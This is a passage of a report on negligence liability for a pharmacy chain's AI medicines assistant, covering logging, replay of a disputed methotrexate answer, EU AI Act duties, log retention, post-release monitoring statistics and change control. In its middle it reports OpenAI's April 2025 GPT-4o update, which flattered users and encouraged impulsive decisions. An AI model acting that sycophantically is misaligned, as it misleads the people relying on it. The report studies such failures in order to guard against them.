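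A successful replay would give the chain good evidence that the log is complete and genuine. But 200 replays with one seed would produce the same answer 200 times, which wouldn't show how often other patients would get it.

Ordinary code, such as the dose filter, is easier to check than the model. Engineers can run a logged answer through the same version of the filter and see whether the filter worked as written. They should not rely on the assistant's account of why it gave the answer, because it would generate a new explanation rather than retrieve a record of the original one.

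### What one log entry needs

The Government of Canada's *Event Logging Guidance*, a computer security document, calls for logs with enough information to establish what events occurred and who or what caused them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, lists some general parts of a log entry: a timestamp, the source, the type of event, the data itself and a severity label. An entry for the pharmacy's assistant might contain the following details.

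| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time, conversation number and step | Engineers can put entries from several systems in order |
| Model version | The chain can check that it was running the model it tested |
| Version of the assistant's instructions | Editing one line can change many answers |
| Settings, such as temperature | A rerun at another temperature would measure something else |
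| Input, including the whole conversation so far | The patient may have mentioned a kidney problem 20 messages earlier |
| Text of the retrieved documents | The leaflet may have been wrong, or the model may have misread it |
| Tool calls and what came back | The assistant may have answered without seeing the patient's prescriptions |
| Output, both as generated and as displayed | A filter may have altered the answer |
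| Safeguard decisions | Engineers need to know which version of a filter ran, what it compared and why it passed the answer |
| Human actions | A pharmacist may have approved or changed the answer |
| Seed, if the vendor supplies one | Exact replay is possible only if the draws match |

Leaflets and prescription records change, so the chain needs to save the leaflet's text or link to an archived edition that nobody can alter. The log should also include what the prescription lookup returned at the time.

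When one answer passes through several systems, differences between their clocks can make log entries appear out of order. If the filter's clock runs two seconds slow, the filter may appear to have approved an answer before the model wrote it. The ISO/IEC draft requires timestamps accurate enough for the type of event, and says entries should follow the order of events where technically feasible. Numbering the steps helps establish their order when the clocks don't match.

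Some of the most useful log entries record that an expected step did not happen. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event. If the assistant skips the prescription lookup, the chain should log the omission. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the assistant skipped the lookup or the logging software failed to record it.

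### One disputed answer

Suppose that just before midnight on April 14, a 71-year-old woman tells the assistant that she forgot yesterday's methotrexate. The assistant tells her to take 10 mg now and 10 mg every day after that. She follows this advice for six days and is hospitalized. In June her lawyer sends the chain a screenshot.

The chain first finds the conversation in its log and confirms that the screenshot is genuine and that the model version and instructions match the approved release. The assistant retrieved the correct leaflet, with instructions to take the drug once a week. It also tried to look up her prescription, but the lookup timed out after three seconds and the model answered anyway. The dose filter passed the answer because 10 mg was below the largest single dose on its list, 25 mg. The filter did not check how often she was to take the drug, and no pharmacist saw the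 conversation.

Both sides can already name two precautions the chain omitted, without rerunning anything. The chain could have stopped the assistant from giving doses when the lookup fails, and it could have made the filter check frequency as well as quantity. Applying Hand's formula requires a specific precaution like these, and the patient's lawyer might never have found one without the log.

Engineers then run the same model version 200 times on the recorded context, at the same temperature. They feed it the saved timeout instead of letting it query the live database, because the woman's prescriptions have changed since April. Pharmacists grade the answers without knowing which set of runs they came from. Of the 200 answers, 14 contain the instruction to take methotrexate every day.

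The estimated rate is 7%, with a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 3.9% to 11.5%. Repeating one question is appropriate here because the lawyer wants to know how risky this situation was.

The engineers also run the same context 200 times with a working lookup, and none of those answers is dangerous. If the timeout made no difference, the chance of all 14 failures falling among the timeout runs would be about one in 20,000. The timeout therefore very probably made the situation much more dangerous. If the log had omitted the timeout, the engineers would have run only the version with a working lookup. They would have told the court that the failure rate was probably below 1.5%, which would have been wrong for the situation the patient was in.

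The log can also help the chain find other victims. If 40 conversations about methotrexate hit a timeout that month, and each was about as likely as this one to produce the same advice, around three patients received it. The chain should read all 40 transcripts and phone every patient who received that advice.

The rate also bears on causation. At 7%, a release test with 50 conversations like this one would have had a 97% chance of exposing the fault. That damages the chain's case if it never tested what happens when lookups time out. If it did test this and got good results, the log may help it show that something changed afterwards.

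All of this assumes the vendor still offers the April model in June. If the vendor has retired it, the chain can still reconstruct the event, but a rerun on the new model would estimate only that model's failure rate. The chain should therefore rerun disputed answers as soon as it hears of them, and any contract term requiring notice of updates should also cover retirements.

Even if all 200 runs had been safe, the log would still prove that the woman received the dangerous answer.

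### What the EU AI Act will require

European Union law includes logging duties for high-risk AI systems, though they do not apply yet. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, these systems must be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after release and the deployer monitor it during use.

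The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, as *Record-keeping* points out, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, although a medicines assistant that logged only times and error codes would probably defeat the purpose of Article 12.

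Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. In the wording reprinted by activemind.legal, the deployers' duty applies "to the extent such logs are under their control", unless other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. Deployers must also monitor the system and inform providers and authorities of risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

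Under the Act, a "provider" includes anyone who has an AI system developed and puts it into service under their own name, even if another company trained the model. A pharmacy chain that turned a general model into a branded medicines assistant could easily be both provider and deployer. It would still not control the vendor's server logs, such as records of batching or unannounced updates, so it would need a contract to get them.

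The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to the current annotated texts of *Article 12* and *Article 26*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. A medicines assistant would most likely come under the later date, and only if EU law treated it as a medical device that needs outside assessment. An American chain with no European business has no duty under the Act.

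### Two unfinished standards

Late standards were one reason for the delay. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one, EN 18229-1, had gone out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. By October, the European programme had produced only a standard on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to the updated edition of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The catalogue entry for EN 18229-1 lists a publication date of May 30, 2027. The details below come from drafts and could change.

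ISO/IEC 24970 is the more technical of the two. It groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

- Operation covers software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests.
- Automated monitoring covers detected attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain and model drift.
- Human oversight covers interventions by people.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises what a log must capture. Much of it concerns errors: the code, message, severity, impact and context, the failed operation, any retries or fallback, whether the system notified the user, and how it escalated and recovered. Logs also need timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

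These fields would have captured the failed prescription lookup very well. They would have captured the dangerous answer less well, because a fluent sentence recommending daily methotrexate does not produce an error code. To capture that answer, the chain would have to rely on the triggers for user requests and their outcomes, and record the full text of both.

Under the draft, organisations should also choose which events to log according to risk, and explain and justify their criteria. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. A new assistant should therefore start with fuller logs than its designers think they need, because engineers can remove a useless field later but cannot recover data that nobody saved.

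EN 18229-1 is meant to connect this technical work to the Act. Its definition of traceability requires logs from which someone can reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An authority or the provider must be able to use that account to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition doesn't require exact replay, which is sensible for nondeterministic models.

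Negligence law requires more than this definition does. The pharmacy's assistant was running the approved version and answering the kind of question it was built for, so it would pass both checks. The patient's case depends on why the assistant gave a dangerous answer and whether the chain could have prevented it. A log designed only to meet the definition might omit the filter's reasoning or the missing lookup.

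The European draft also requires providers to choose a level of traceability based on the hazards they have identified. The first question in its table of levels is whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to its source. Liver damage from methotrexate may be discovered long after the conversation, so this rule could require the chain to keep logs well beyond six months.

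### Showing that nobody changed the log

The chain controls the evidence against it, and a plaintiff's lawyer will ask whether anyone edited the log. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. If H is the hash function, the software can link each entry to the one before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Anyone who alters the April 14 entry must recalculate every later hash. If the chain sends the latest hash to an outside company each night, that company's copy will no longer match the recalculated version. The company never needs to see a patient's conversation, because nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text.

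U.S. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually by comparing hashes, instead of testifying at trial. The certificate establishes only that the copy is faithful. If the logging software recorded the wrong model version, the hashes will still match. Comparing hashes also won't reveal an entry that the software never wrote, although a gap in the step numbers might.

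The log's location also matters, especially if the assistant can use tools that write or delete files. A working draft from ETSI, a European standards body, covers network management software but contains two rules that suit an AI system. The running process must be unable to overwrite its log output, and the write-only storage must be outside the system's own deployment, as a related ETSI revision specifies. The assistant could then add entries but not alter them, and the engineers who maintain it shouldn't have permission to alter them either.

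### How much to keep, and for how long

Keeping logs for only six months is risky for a pharmacy. Most American states give injured people between one and six years to sue, commonly two or three, and children often get longer. If the woman's lawyer had written in December instead of June, a chain that deleted logs after six months would no longer have had the records needed to reconstruct what happened.

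Storage costs are a weak excuse for not keeping logs. If a conversation and its retrieved documents take up 200 kilobytes, 50,000 conversations a month add 10 gigabytes of logs each month, or 360 gigabytes over three years. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing all 360 gigabytes costs about $7 a month.

Recording the model's score for every possible token would take far more storage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four bytes per score, a conversation with 2,000 tokens of output would take up 800 megabytes. A month of conversations would fill 40 terabytes, and keeping three years of scores would cost about $29,000 a month. The chain could reasonably save the scores for a small sample of conversations, if the vendor supplies them at all.

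A much larger service might have to sample the conversations too. Suppose a firm keeps all 1,000 conversations that its safeguards flagged in a month, plus a random 5% of the other 49,000. Reviewers find three serious failures among the flagged conversations and one among the 2,450 sampled from the rest. The firm counts that one failure as 20 because it kept only a twentieth of the unflagged conversations, so the estimated total is 23. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends so heavily on one conversation, and the true total could be close to 100.

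The bigger problem is that a firm can't reconstruct most patients' cases from a sample. The methotrexate answer passed every safeguard, so this scheme would have had a 95% chance of discarding it. A firm that must sample would do better to keep everything for several months, while most complaints come in, and then delete some of the older logs. Software should select which logs to keep by a random rule fixed in advance, so that nobody can accuse the firm of choosing the harmless ones.

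Privacy is a stronger reason to limit logs. The transcripts reveal patients' illnesses, and a thief who copied three years of them would get 1.8 million conversations. The US federal health privacy rules under HIPAA generally apply to pharmacies and to vendors that handle patient data for them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. Its right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, but the firm has to justify relying on that exception.

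One answer is to separate the events from the sensitive text. ISO's *Health informatics* (2026), a draft standard on audit trails for electronic health records, has the audit log hold identifiers and links to the record instead of health information. The pharmacy could do the same and keep its transcripts in a separate store that only a few people can open. It could also replace names with codes and restrict access to the key. It should be careful about removing anything else, because a patient's age or kidney function may be what made a dose dangerous.

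A written policy doesn't prove that any of this works. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that these cover their AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. As an inexpensive test, the chain can pick a random five-month-old conversation each quarter and ask an engineer to recover all of it. The dated results would belong in the evidence file.

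### When records are missing

A firm may generally delete logs on a routine schedule until it has reason to expect a lawsuit. After that, it must take reasonable steps to preserve anything relevant. The chain's duty to do so began no later than the lawyer's letter in June. If the woman had phoned from hospital in April to complain, the duty would probably have begun then.

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies when a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the records and they can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost them, only after finding that the party intended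 to deprive its opponent of the information. State courts have their own rules, and New York's also allow an adverse inference when records were destroyed through carelessness.

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much trouble missing data can cause, even if it is later found. In 2019 a Tesla using its Autopilot system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla said for years that it could not find the data the car had recorded around the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer showing that the car had sent Tesla a recording shortly after the crash. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

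In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. This was a product liability case, and nobody can tell from the verdict how much the missing data influenced the jury. The case is also a poor example of the most severe sanctions under Rule 37(e), because the data survived. It still shows why a firm should know where its logs go. The pharmacy chain could make the same mistake in good faith if its lawyers searched its own servers and forgot that the filter's supplier kept a separate log.

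A court can also order a firm to keep logs that it had promised users it would delete. In the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on May 13, 2025 to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended that September.

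The publishers wanted the logs mainly to learn how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, which can be estimated from a sample. Judge Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. A sample would be of little use to the woman who took methotrexate every day, because she needs the log of her own conversation.

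The pharmacy chain should build its deletion software so that staff can suspend deletion for one patient, one drug or one model version. The chain could then preserve her conversation and the 40 others that hit a timeout, and propose a narrow preservation order to the court. If the software can only delete everything or nothing, a judge may have little choice but to order the chain to keep everything.

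## Monitoring and re-testing after release

The log used to explain the methotrexate answer in June already existed in April. If a pharmacist had read that month's 40 methotrexate conversations with failed lookups, they would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer. The chain supplies every answer itself, so a court would judge each one by what the chain knew or should have known when it gave that answer. Results from a March release test also become less applicable through drift, which is a change over time in inputs, model or performance.

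### The monitoring loop

A monitoring programme for the pharmacy's assistant could work like this:

1. Software draws about 33 conversations a day at random from the log, or 1,000 a month.
2. A pharmacist grades each one, using the failure definitions from the release test.
3. The chain adds the grades to a running record and compares it with the release limit.
4. If the record triggers an alarm, or a single serious failure turns up, engineers reconstruct what happened and look for other patients who got the same advice. Someone phones those patients the same day.
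5. Engineers correct the fault and test the correction before it goes live.
6. Whoever made each decision signs and dates it, with the evidence they had at the time. This includes decisions to do nothing.

The last step is easy to neglect because it feels like paperwork, but it matters if the chain leaves the assistant running after an alarm. The reason for that decision may be the main issue at trial, and without a written record, people are unlikely to remember it accurately two years later.

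### Random review and flagged conversations

Reviewing a sample of 1,000 conversations each month costs $3,500. If the assistant makes a serious error in 0.1% of conversations, the sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At the chain's own limit of 0.01%, the chance is less than 10%. A month's sample with no serious errors therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3%, or 150 errors a month. A year of samples with no serious errors would lower that bound to 0.025%, provided the system stayed the same throughout.

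Minor failures give faster feedback. At the limit of one in 50, the sample should contain about 20 of them. If that rate doubled, the chain would probably notice within a month and have a reason to check whether serious failures had also risen, though they might not have.

The chain will also want to read conversations that its safeguards flag, since dangerous answers are much more common among them. Suppose the filter flags 1,000 conversations in a month and pharmacists find four serious failures. The total for that month is at least four, but it depends on how many the filter missed. It was probably about five if the filter catches 80% of serious failures, or about 20 if it catches 20%.

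A random sample avoids this problem because every conversation has the same chance of selection, whether or not the filter flagged it. If the graders are accurate, the failure rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate across all conversations. The chain still needs flagged review to find particular patients quickly, but it also needs random review to estimate how many patients flagged review misses.

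### When to raise the alarm

With so few serious failures in each month's sample, it is hard to tell bad luck from a real deterioration. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a running score that adds up weak evidence over time. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. After each graded conversation, the chain updates the score S:

S = max(0, S + w)

To watch for a rise from 0.02% to 0.1%, w is +1.609 for a failure and −0.0008 for a pass. These are the same weights as in Wald's sequential test before release, but here the score cannot fall below zero. Without that floor, two years of clean reviews would take the score to about −19. The assistant would then have to fail 12 times to bring it back to zero, which would delay the detection of a new fault.

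Suppose the chain sets the alarm at 3. One failure raises the score from zero to 1.609. After 200 passes it has fallen to 1.449, and a second failure raises it to 3.058, which triggers the alarm. If the second failure had come after 1,000 passes instead, the score would have reached only 2.42.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The averages below assume 1,000 random reviews a month and a score of zero when the rise begins.

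| Alarm threshold | Time between false alarms at 0.02% | Delay after a rise to 0.1% | Serious failures among patients during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (any failure triggers it) | 5 months | 1 month | 50 |
| 3 | Nearly 5 years | 3.2 months | 160 |
| 4 | Nearly 15 years | 4.4 months | 220 |

The chain could shorten the three-month delay by having a language model grade all 50,000 conversations and pharmacists check the ones it flags. With the 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity assumed earlier, the pharmacists would read about 500 wrongly flagged conversations a month, at a cost of $1,750. If the chain counted only confirmed failures, adjusted the weights and raised the threshold to 8, it would detect the same rise in about a week, after some 12 serious failures. It would get a false alarm about once in 20 years.

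Compared with random review at a threshold of 3, this would prevent nearly 120 extra failures each time such a rise occurred, or about $590,000 in losses at $5,000 each. If the grader cost another $1,750 a month to run, one such rise every 14 years would be enough for the arrangement to pay for itself. A chain that monitored only by random review would therefore have some difficulty showing reasonable care under Hand's formula. It would still need random review, though, because the automated grader may miss a new kind of failure.

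### Checking every day

Many firms instead watch a dashboard and check each day whether recent results differ significantly from the old ones. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for one fixed sample, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model never changes.

*Who Drifted* (2026) compared ways of telling whether a rise in bad grades comes from the system or from the language model that grades it. One method, which the paper calls the industry standard, tests a recent window of results against a baseline at the 5% significance level after every observation. It raised false alarms on 67% of the streams without drift from one dataset and 75% of those from another. When there was a real change, the alarm came before the change in 10 of 60 runs on one dataset and 16 of 60 on the other. A method related to CUSUM kept false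 alarms under control after calibration, but missed a subtle shift towards lenient grading.

Newer methods stay valid however often someone checks the results. Most use an e-process, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) connects to betting. For example, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the assistant's failure rate is above 0.02%, at odds that are fair if the rate is exactly 0.02%. The gambler's money is multiplied by 5 at each failure and by about 0.9992 at each pass. If the true rate is 0.02% or lower, the gambler's expected holding is at most $1 whenever the game stops, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

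An alarm at $20 is almost the same as a CUSUM alarm at 3, since the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. The difference is that the e-process has no floor. This limits its chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, whereas CUSUM is certain to raise one eventually. But without a floor, a good history can again hide a new fault, so CUSUM is better for noticing change.

For a lawsuit, the chain could reverse the bet and stake $1 against the claim that the failure rate is 0.1% or more. Each pass multiplies the stake by about 1.0008, and each failure divides it by 5. After 3,743 straight passes, or nearly four months of random review, the stake reaches $20, and the chain can claim a live rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This takes 748 more conversations than the fixed test, which needed 2,995, because the chain can check the result every day and stop whenever it is good enough.

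These guarantees depend on assumptions that real data can violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied one family of such detectors to real streams of forecasts and got alarms in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold it tried. It recommends reporting how often a detector fires on clean data. In its experiments, the benefit came from a part of the system that had no guarantee, and the automatic response to the alarms caused the harm. If an alarm automatically shut down the pharmacy's assistant, patients could be left without advice all night. A better first response is to send the riskiest questions to a pharmacist and grade another 1,000 conversations within two days.

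Drift can also be harmless. In flu season the questions change, but the assistant may answer the new ones well. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to methods that respond only to shifts that make performance worse, and notes that nobody had applied them to judging governance evidence. A firm that doesn't use e-processes therefore probably isn't careless on Choi's account of the prudent modeler. It has less excuse for a dashboard that gives false alarms most of the time, because staff soon learn to ignore it.

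### Complaints, near misses and incident reports

Complaints arrive without anyone having to look for them, but they are a poor measure of safety, so having none is weak evidence of care. Suppose the assistant injures six patients a year on average. If only one in ten of them realises that the assistant was to blame and reports it, there is a 55% chance that the chain will receive no complaints about injuries in a given year.

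The FDA's national database of device incidents, MAUDE, has the same weakness on a larger scale. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a paper on a blood pressure treatment that doesn't use AI, lists the database's limits. Reporting is passive and incomplete, publicity can prompt a burst of reports, and nobody records how many times doctors used each device, so the reports can't be used to calculate an incident rate. Cohen (2025) examined the reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

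Even a single complaint can be very strong evidence that the chain knew about a fault. Once a parent reports a tenfold dose, the chain can no longer say that this kind of error was unforeseeable. It needs to collect complaints from the app, the phone line and the shop counter in one place. Otherwise three branches might each receive one report of the same fault and treat it as a fluke.

Near misses are failures that hurt nobody, for example because the patient checked the label. With one injury in every 20 serious failures, there are 19 near misses for each injury, so a pharmacy chain that collects them can learn much faster. Pharmacists will report them only if reporting takes about a minute and nobody is blamed.

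The chain can also use random review to find out what patients did with bad advice. Someone already phones the patient whenever a reviewer finds a serious failure, and can ask whether they followed the advice. These calls provide the best available evidence for P₂, the probability that a failure leads to harm, but the evidence accumulates slowly. If two of the first 40 patients had come to harm, the estimate would be 5%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%.

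### An update that had passed its tests

OpenAI published an account of a failure that it caught only after releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it, but none of the release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

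The company watched early use and user feedback for two days and decided something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

This record is mixed evidence of care. OpenAI noticed the problem quickly and was ready to restore an earlier version. But some of its expert testers had said before launch that the model "felt" slightly off, which a plaintiff's lawyer would raise first. The company released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

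User ratings were also a bad measure of this fault, because people tend to like flattery. The pharmacy chain shouldn't use satisfaction scores to grade answers either, because a patient who asks whether they can drink on their antibiotic will probably give a thumbs-up to "yes" even when it's wrong.

### Controlling changes to the model

The simplest protection against a bad update is version pinning, in which the vendor agrees to keep serving one dated version of the model until the customer chooses to switch. A pinned chain also goes without the vendor's improvements, and pinning can't last forever because vendors retire old versions. The chain should negotiate a notice period for retirement that is longer than its release test takes.

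A vendor might still change something without notice. According to Covington, the FDA has asked how device makers should detect such updates, and has mentioned contracts and technical controls. One technical control is to repeat a fixed set of questions every night, which Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. The chain can compare failure rates but can't look for identical answers, because the model's answers can vary even when nothing has changed.

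Suppose the nightly set has 200 hard questions, and the current version fails about 20 of them. If the chain investigates whenever 33 or more fail, it can expect no more than about one false alarm a year. An update that doubled the failure rate would trigger the alarm on the first night about 90% of the time. The alarm shows that something has changed, but it gives almost no information about failures that occur once in 10,000 conversations, so the chain still has to repeat the release test before relying on the new version.

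The chain should also run a regression test, which checks whether old faults have come back. Running each old question once is not enough. The assistant gave the daily methotrexate advice in 7% of runs, so if the fault returned at that rate, one run would miss it 93% of the time, while 42 runs would catch it 95% of the time. The chain can do the same for every serious fault in its records.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works only if that version still exists and is still compatible with the rest of the system. The chain should therefore practise it, as it practises recovering logs. Until it does, the only fallback it can rely on is the recorded message that tells patients to call back at eight. The running count of clean conversations restarts at zero after any change of version, so a chain whose vendor replaces the model every month never gets past 1,000 random reviews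 of any one version.

Lenz points out that under the FDA's current quality rule a design change triggers new verification, but a generative model's performance can drift without a design change. The chain therefore needs its own list of triggers for re-testing, such as a new model version, edited instructions, a CUSUM alarm or a marked shift in who is using the assistant. The FDA doesn't seem to have a settled list. In September 2025 it asked for comments on triggers for reassessment, among other subjects, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

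When a manufacturer applies to the FDA to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Innolitics' founder told an FDA committee that it was like "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The details still aren't fixed, and *From Bench to Bedside* says they may differ between countries.

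The pharmacy could write such a plan for itself even if its assistant isn't a device. The plan might let a new model version go live if it has no more than two serious failures in 6,300 fresh conversations and passes 42 test runs for each old fault. Writing down these criteria before the vendor announces an update has the same advantage as fixing the limits before the release test. The plan works less well for changes the vendor doesn't announce, since nobody can describe them in advance. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes in general, from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation before the change.

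### Whether monitoring can make up for weaker tests

The FDA's discussion paper describes three kinds of monitoring, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026): periodic re-benchmarking against preset thresholds, clinician review of real conversations, and monitoring for drift. The agency asks whether a firm that does this monitoring well could release a device with "greater premarket uncertainty" about its benefits and risks.

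Innolitics argues strongly for monitoring after release. A premarket study tests one version on one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring covers whatever version patients are using and can find failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics is a consultancy for device makers, so it has an interest in a lighter process, but its argument doesn't depend on that. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues similarly that many AI devices behave unpredictably in ways that emerge only after deployment. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has also said that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions.

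The objection to monitoring is that it finds failures only after they have affected people. Abulibdeh and colleagues criticised AI devices in general on this ground in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026, the day after the FDA's paper appeared. They wrote that "patients bear the risks of unproven technologies", according to epocrates, a medical reference service. They want evidence in stages, as for new drugs, with representative validation before clearance and trials across several hospitals afterwards.

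Some evidence also suggests that skipping validation leads to more recalls. *AI Medical Devices Face Early Recall Risks* reports that devices with no published validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with about two for those with clinical evidence. Firms that validate their devices may be more careful in other ways, so the missing studies may not have caused all of the difference.

In the pharmacy example, whether monitoring can reasonably replace release testing seems to depend on how rare the failures are. If the assistant's rate of serious failures is 0.1%, a release test of 2,995 conversations would reject it 95% of the time, for about $10,500. If the chain skipped the test and relied on 1,000 random reviews a month, patients would receive about 160 dangerous answers before the reviews raised an alarm, and about eight patients would be injured. A jury is unlikely to accept the money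 saved as a good reason to skip the test. But to test for failures that occur once in 100,000 conversations, the chain would have to spend over $1 million, and it still might not ask the right questions. For failures that rare, a staged release with close monitoring is probably the most that anyone could reasonably do.

A plan to review outputs after release also doesn't justify a smaller release test if the firm doesn't carry out the reviews. Once the assistant is popular, the firm will face pressure to cut the review budget. If a chain justified a smaller test by promising 1,000 reviews a month and then did 200, a plaintiff could use the shortfall as evidence that the chain did less checking than it had said was needed.

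Lenz doubts that the FDA will make much use of the idea. Its guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allowed data gathered after release to fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

### Who has to do the monitoring

Under the FDA's paper, manufacturers would be responsible for monitoring, though hospitals, clinicians and insurers might also take part, according to MedTech Dive. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

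That is true of the model's design, but one case suggests that the user may be better placed to notice failures. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of its performance in their own hospital. It had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Epic had reported that the model could rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan, the figure was 63%. This model was a conventional predictor, not a chatbot, but the hospital could not have learned from Epic's figures how well it would perform there.

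Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers, and use them to check that the system still complies with the Act. A firm that only waited for complaints would not meet this standard. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. Medical device makers, who already need such a plan under other EU rules, can combine the two.

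Article 72 sets no sample size, review frequency or alarm threshold, so a provider could comply with a much weaker programme than the one described here. The article will also have little practical effect until the Act's postponed requirements for high-risk systems apply, because providers must use the monitoring to check compliance with those requirements.

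## What weight standards, audits and statutes carry

If a patient sued a firm whose weak monitoring programme still satisfied the EU rule, the firm would cite its compliance, and the court would have to decide how much that proved. American courts have considered similar arguments for about a century, in cases about tugboats, ladders and bicycle helmets. They usually treat compliance as useful but not conclusive evidence.

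### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts each morning and evening. Four other tows sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was for worse weather. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* received neither forecast because their only radios, which belonged to the masters personally, were out of order. Each tug lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey.

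In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held tugs liable for lacking radio receivers, even though few tug companies supplied them. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must ultimately say what care requires. A receiver cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and alerted the crew to dangers they could not otherwise learn about.

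*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says that going without a radio was common practice at the time. According to CaseBriefsCo's *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge had found almost the opposite, that radios were nearly universal on coastal tugs. Hand thought there was "no custom at all", since some tugs had radios and some did not. His remark about whole industries therefore went further than the case required, though later courts have followed it.

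Suppose that no pharmacy's dose filter checks how often a patient should take a drug. The chain could offer this as evidence that its filter was reasonable. But the check costs little, and taking weekly methotrexate every day is a well-known danger, so a jury could decide that every pharmacy had been careless. If two competitors already had the check, the chain would be in the same position as the tugs' owner.

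### What 107 cases suggest

For *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) searched the legal database Westlaw and selected 107 cases in which courts discussed industry standards in a relevant way. They conclude that compliance is almost never conclusive and that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself.

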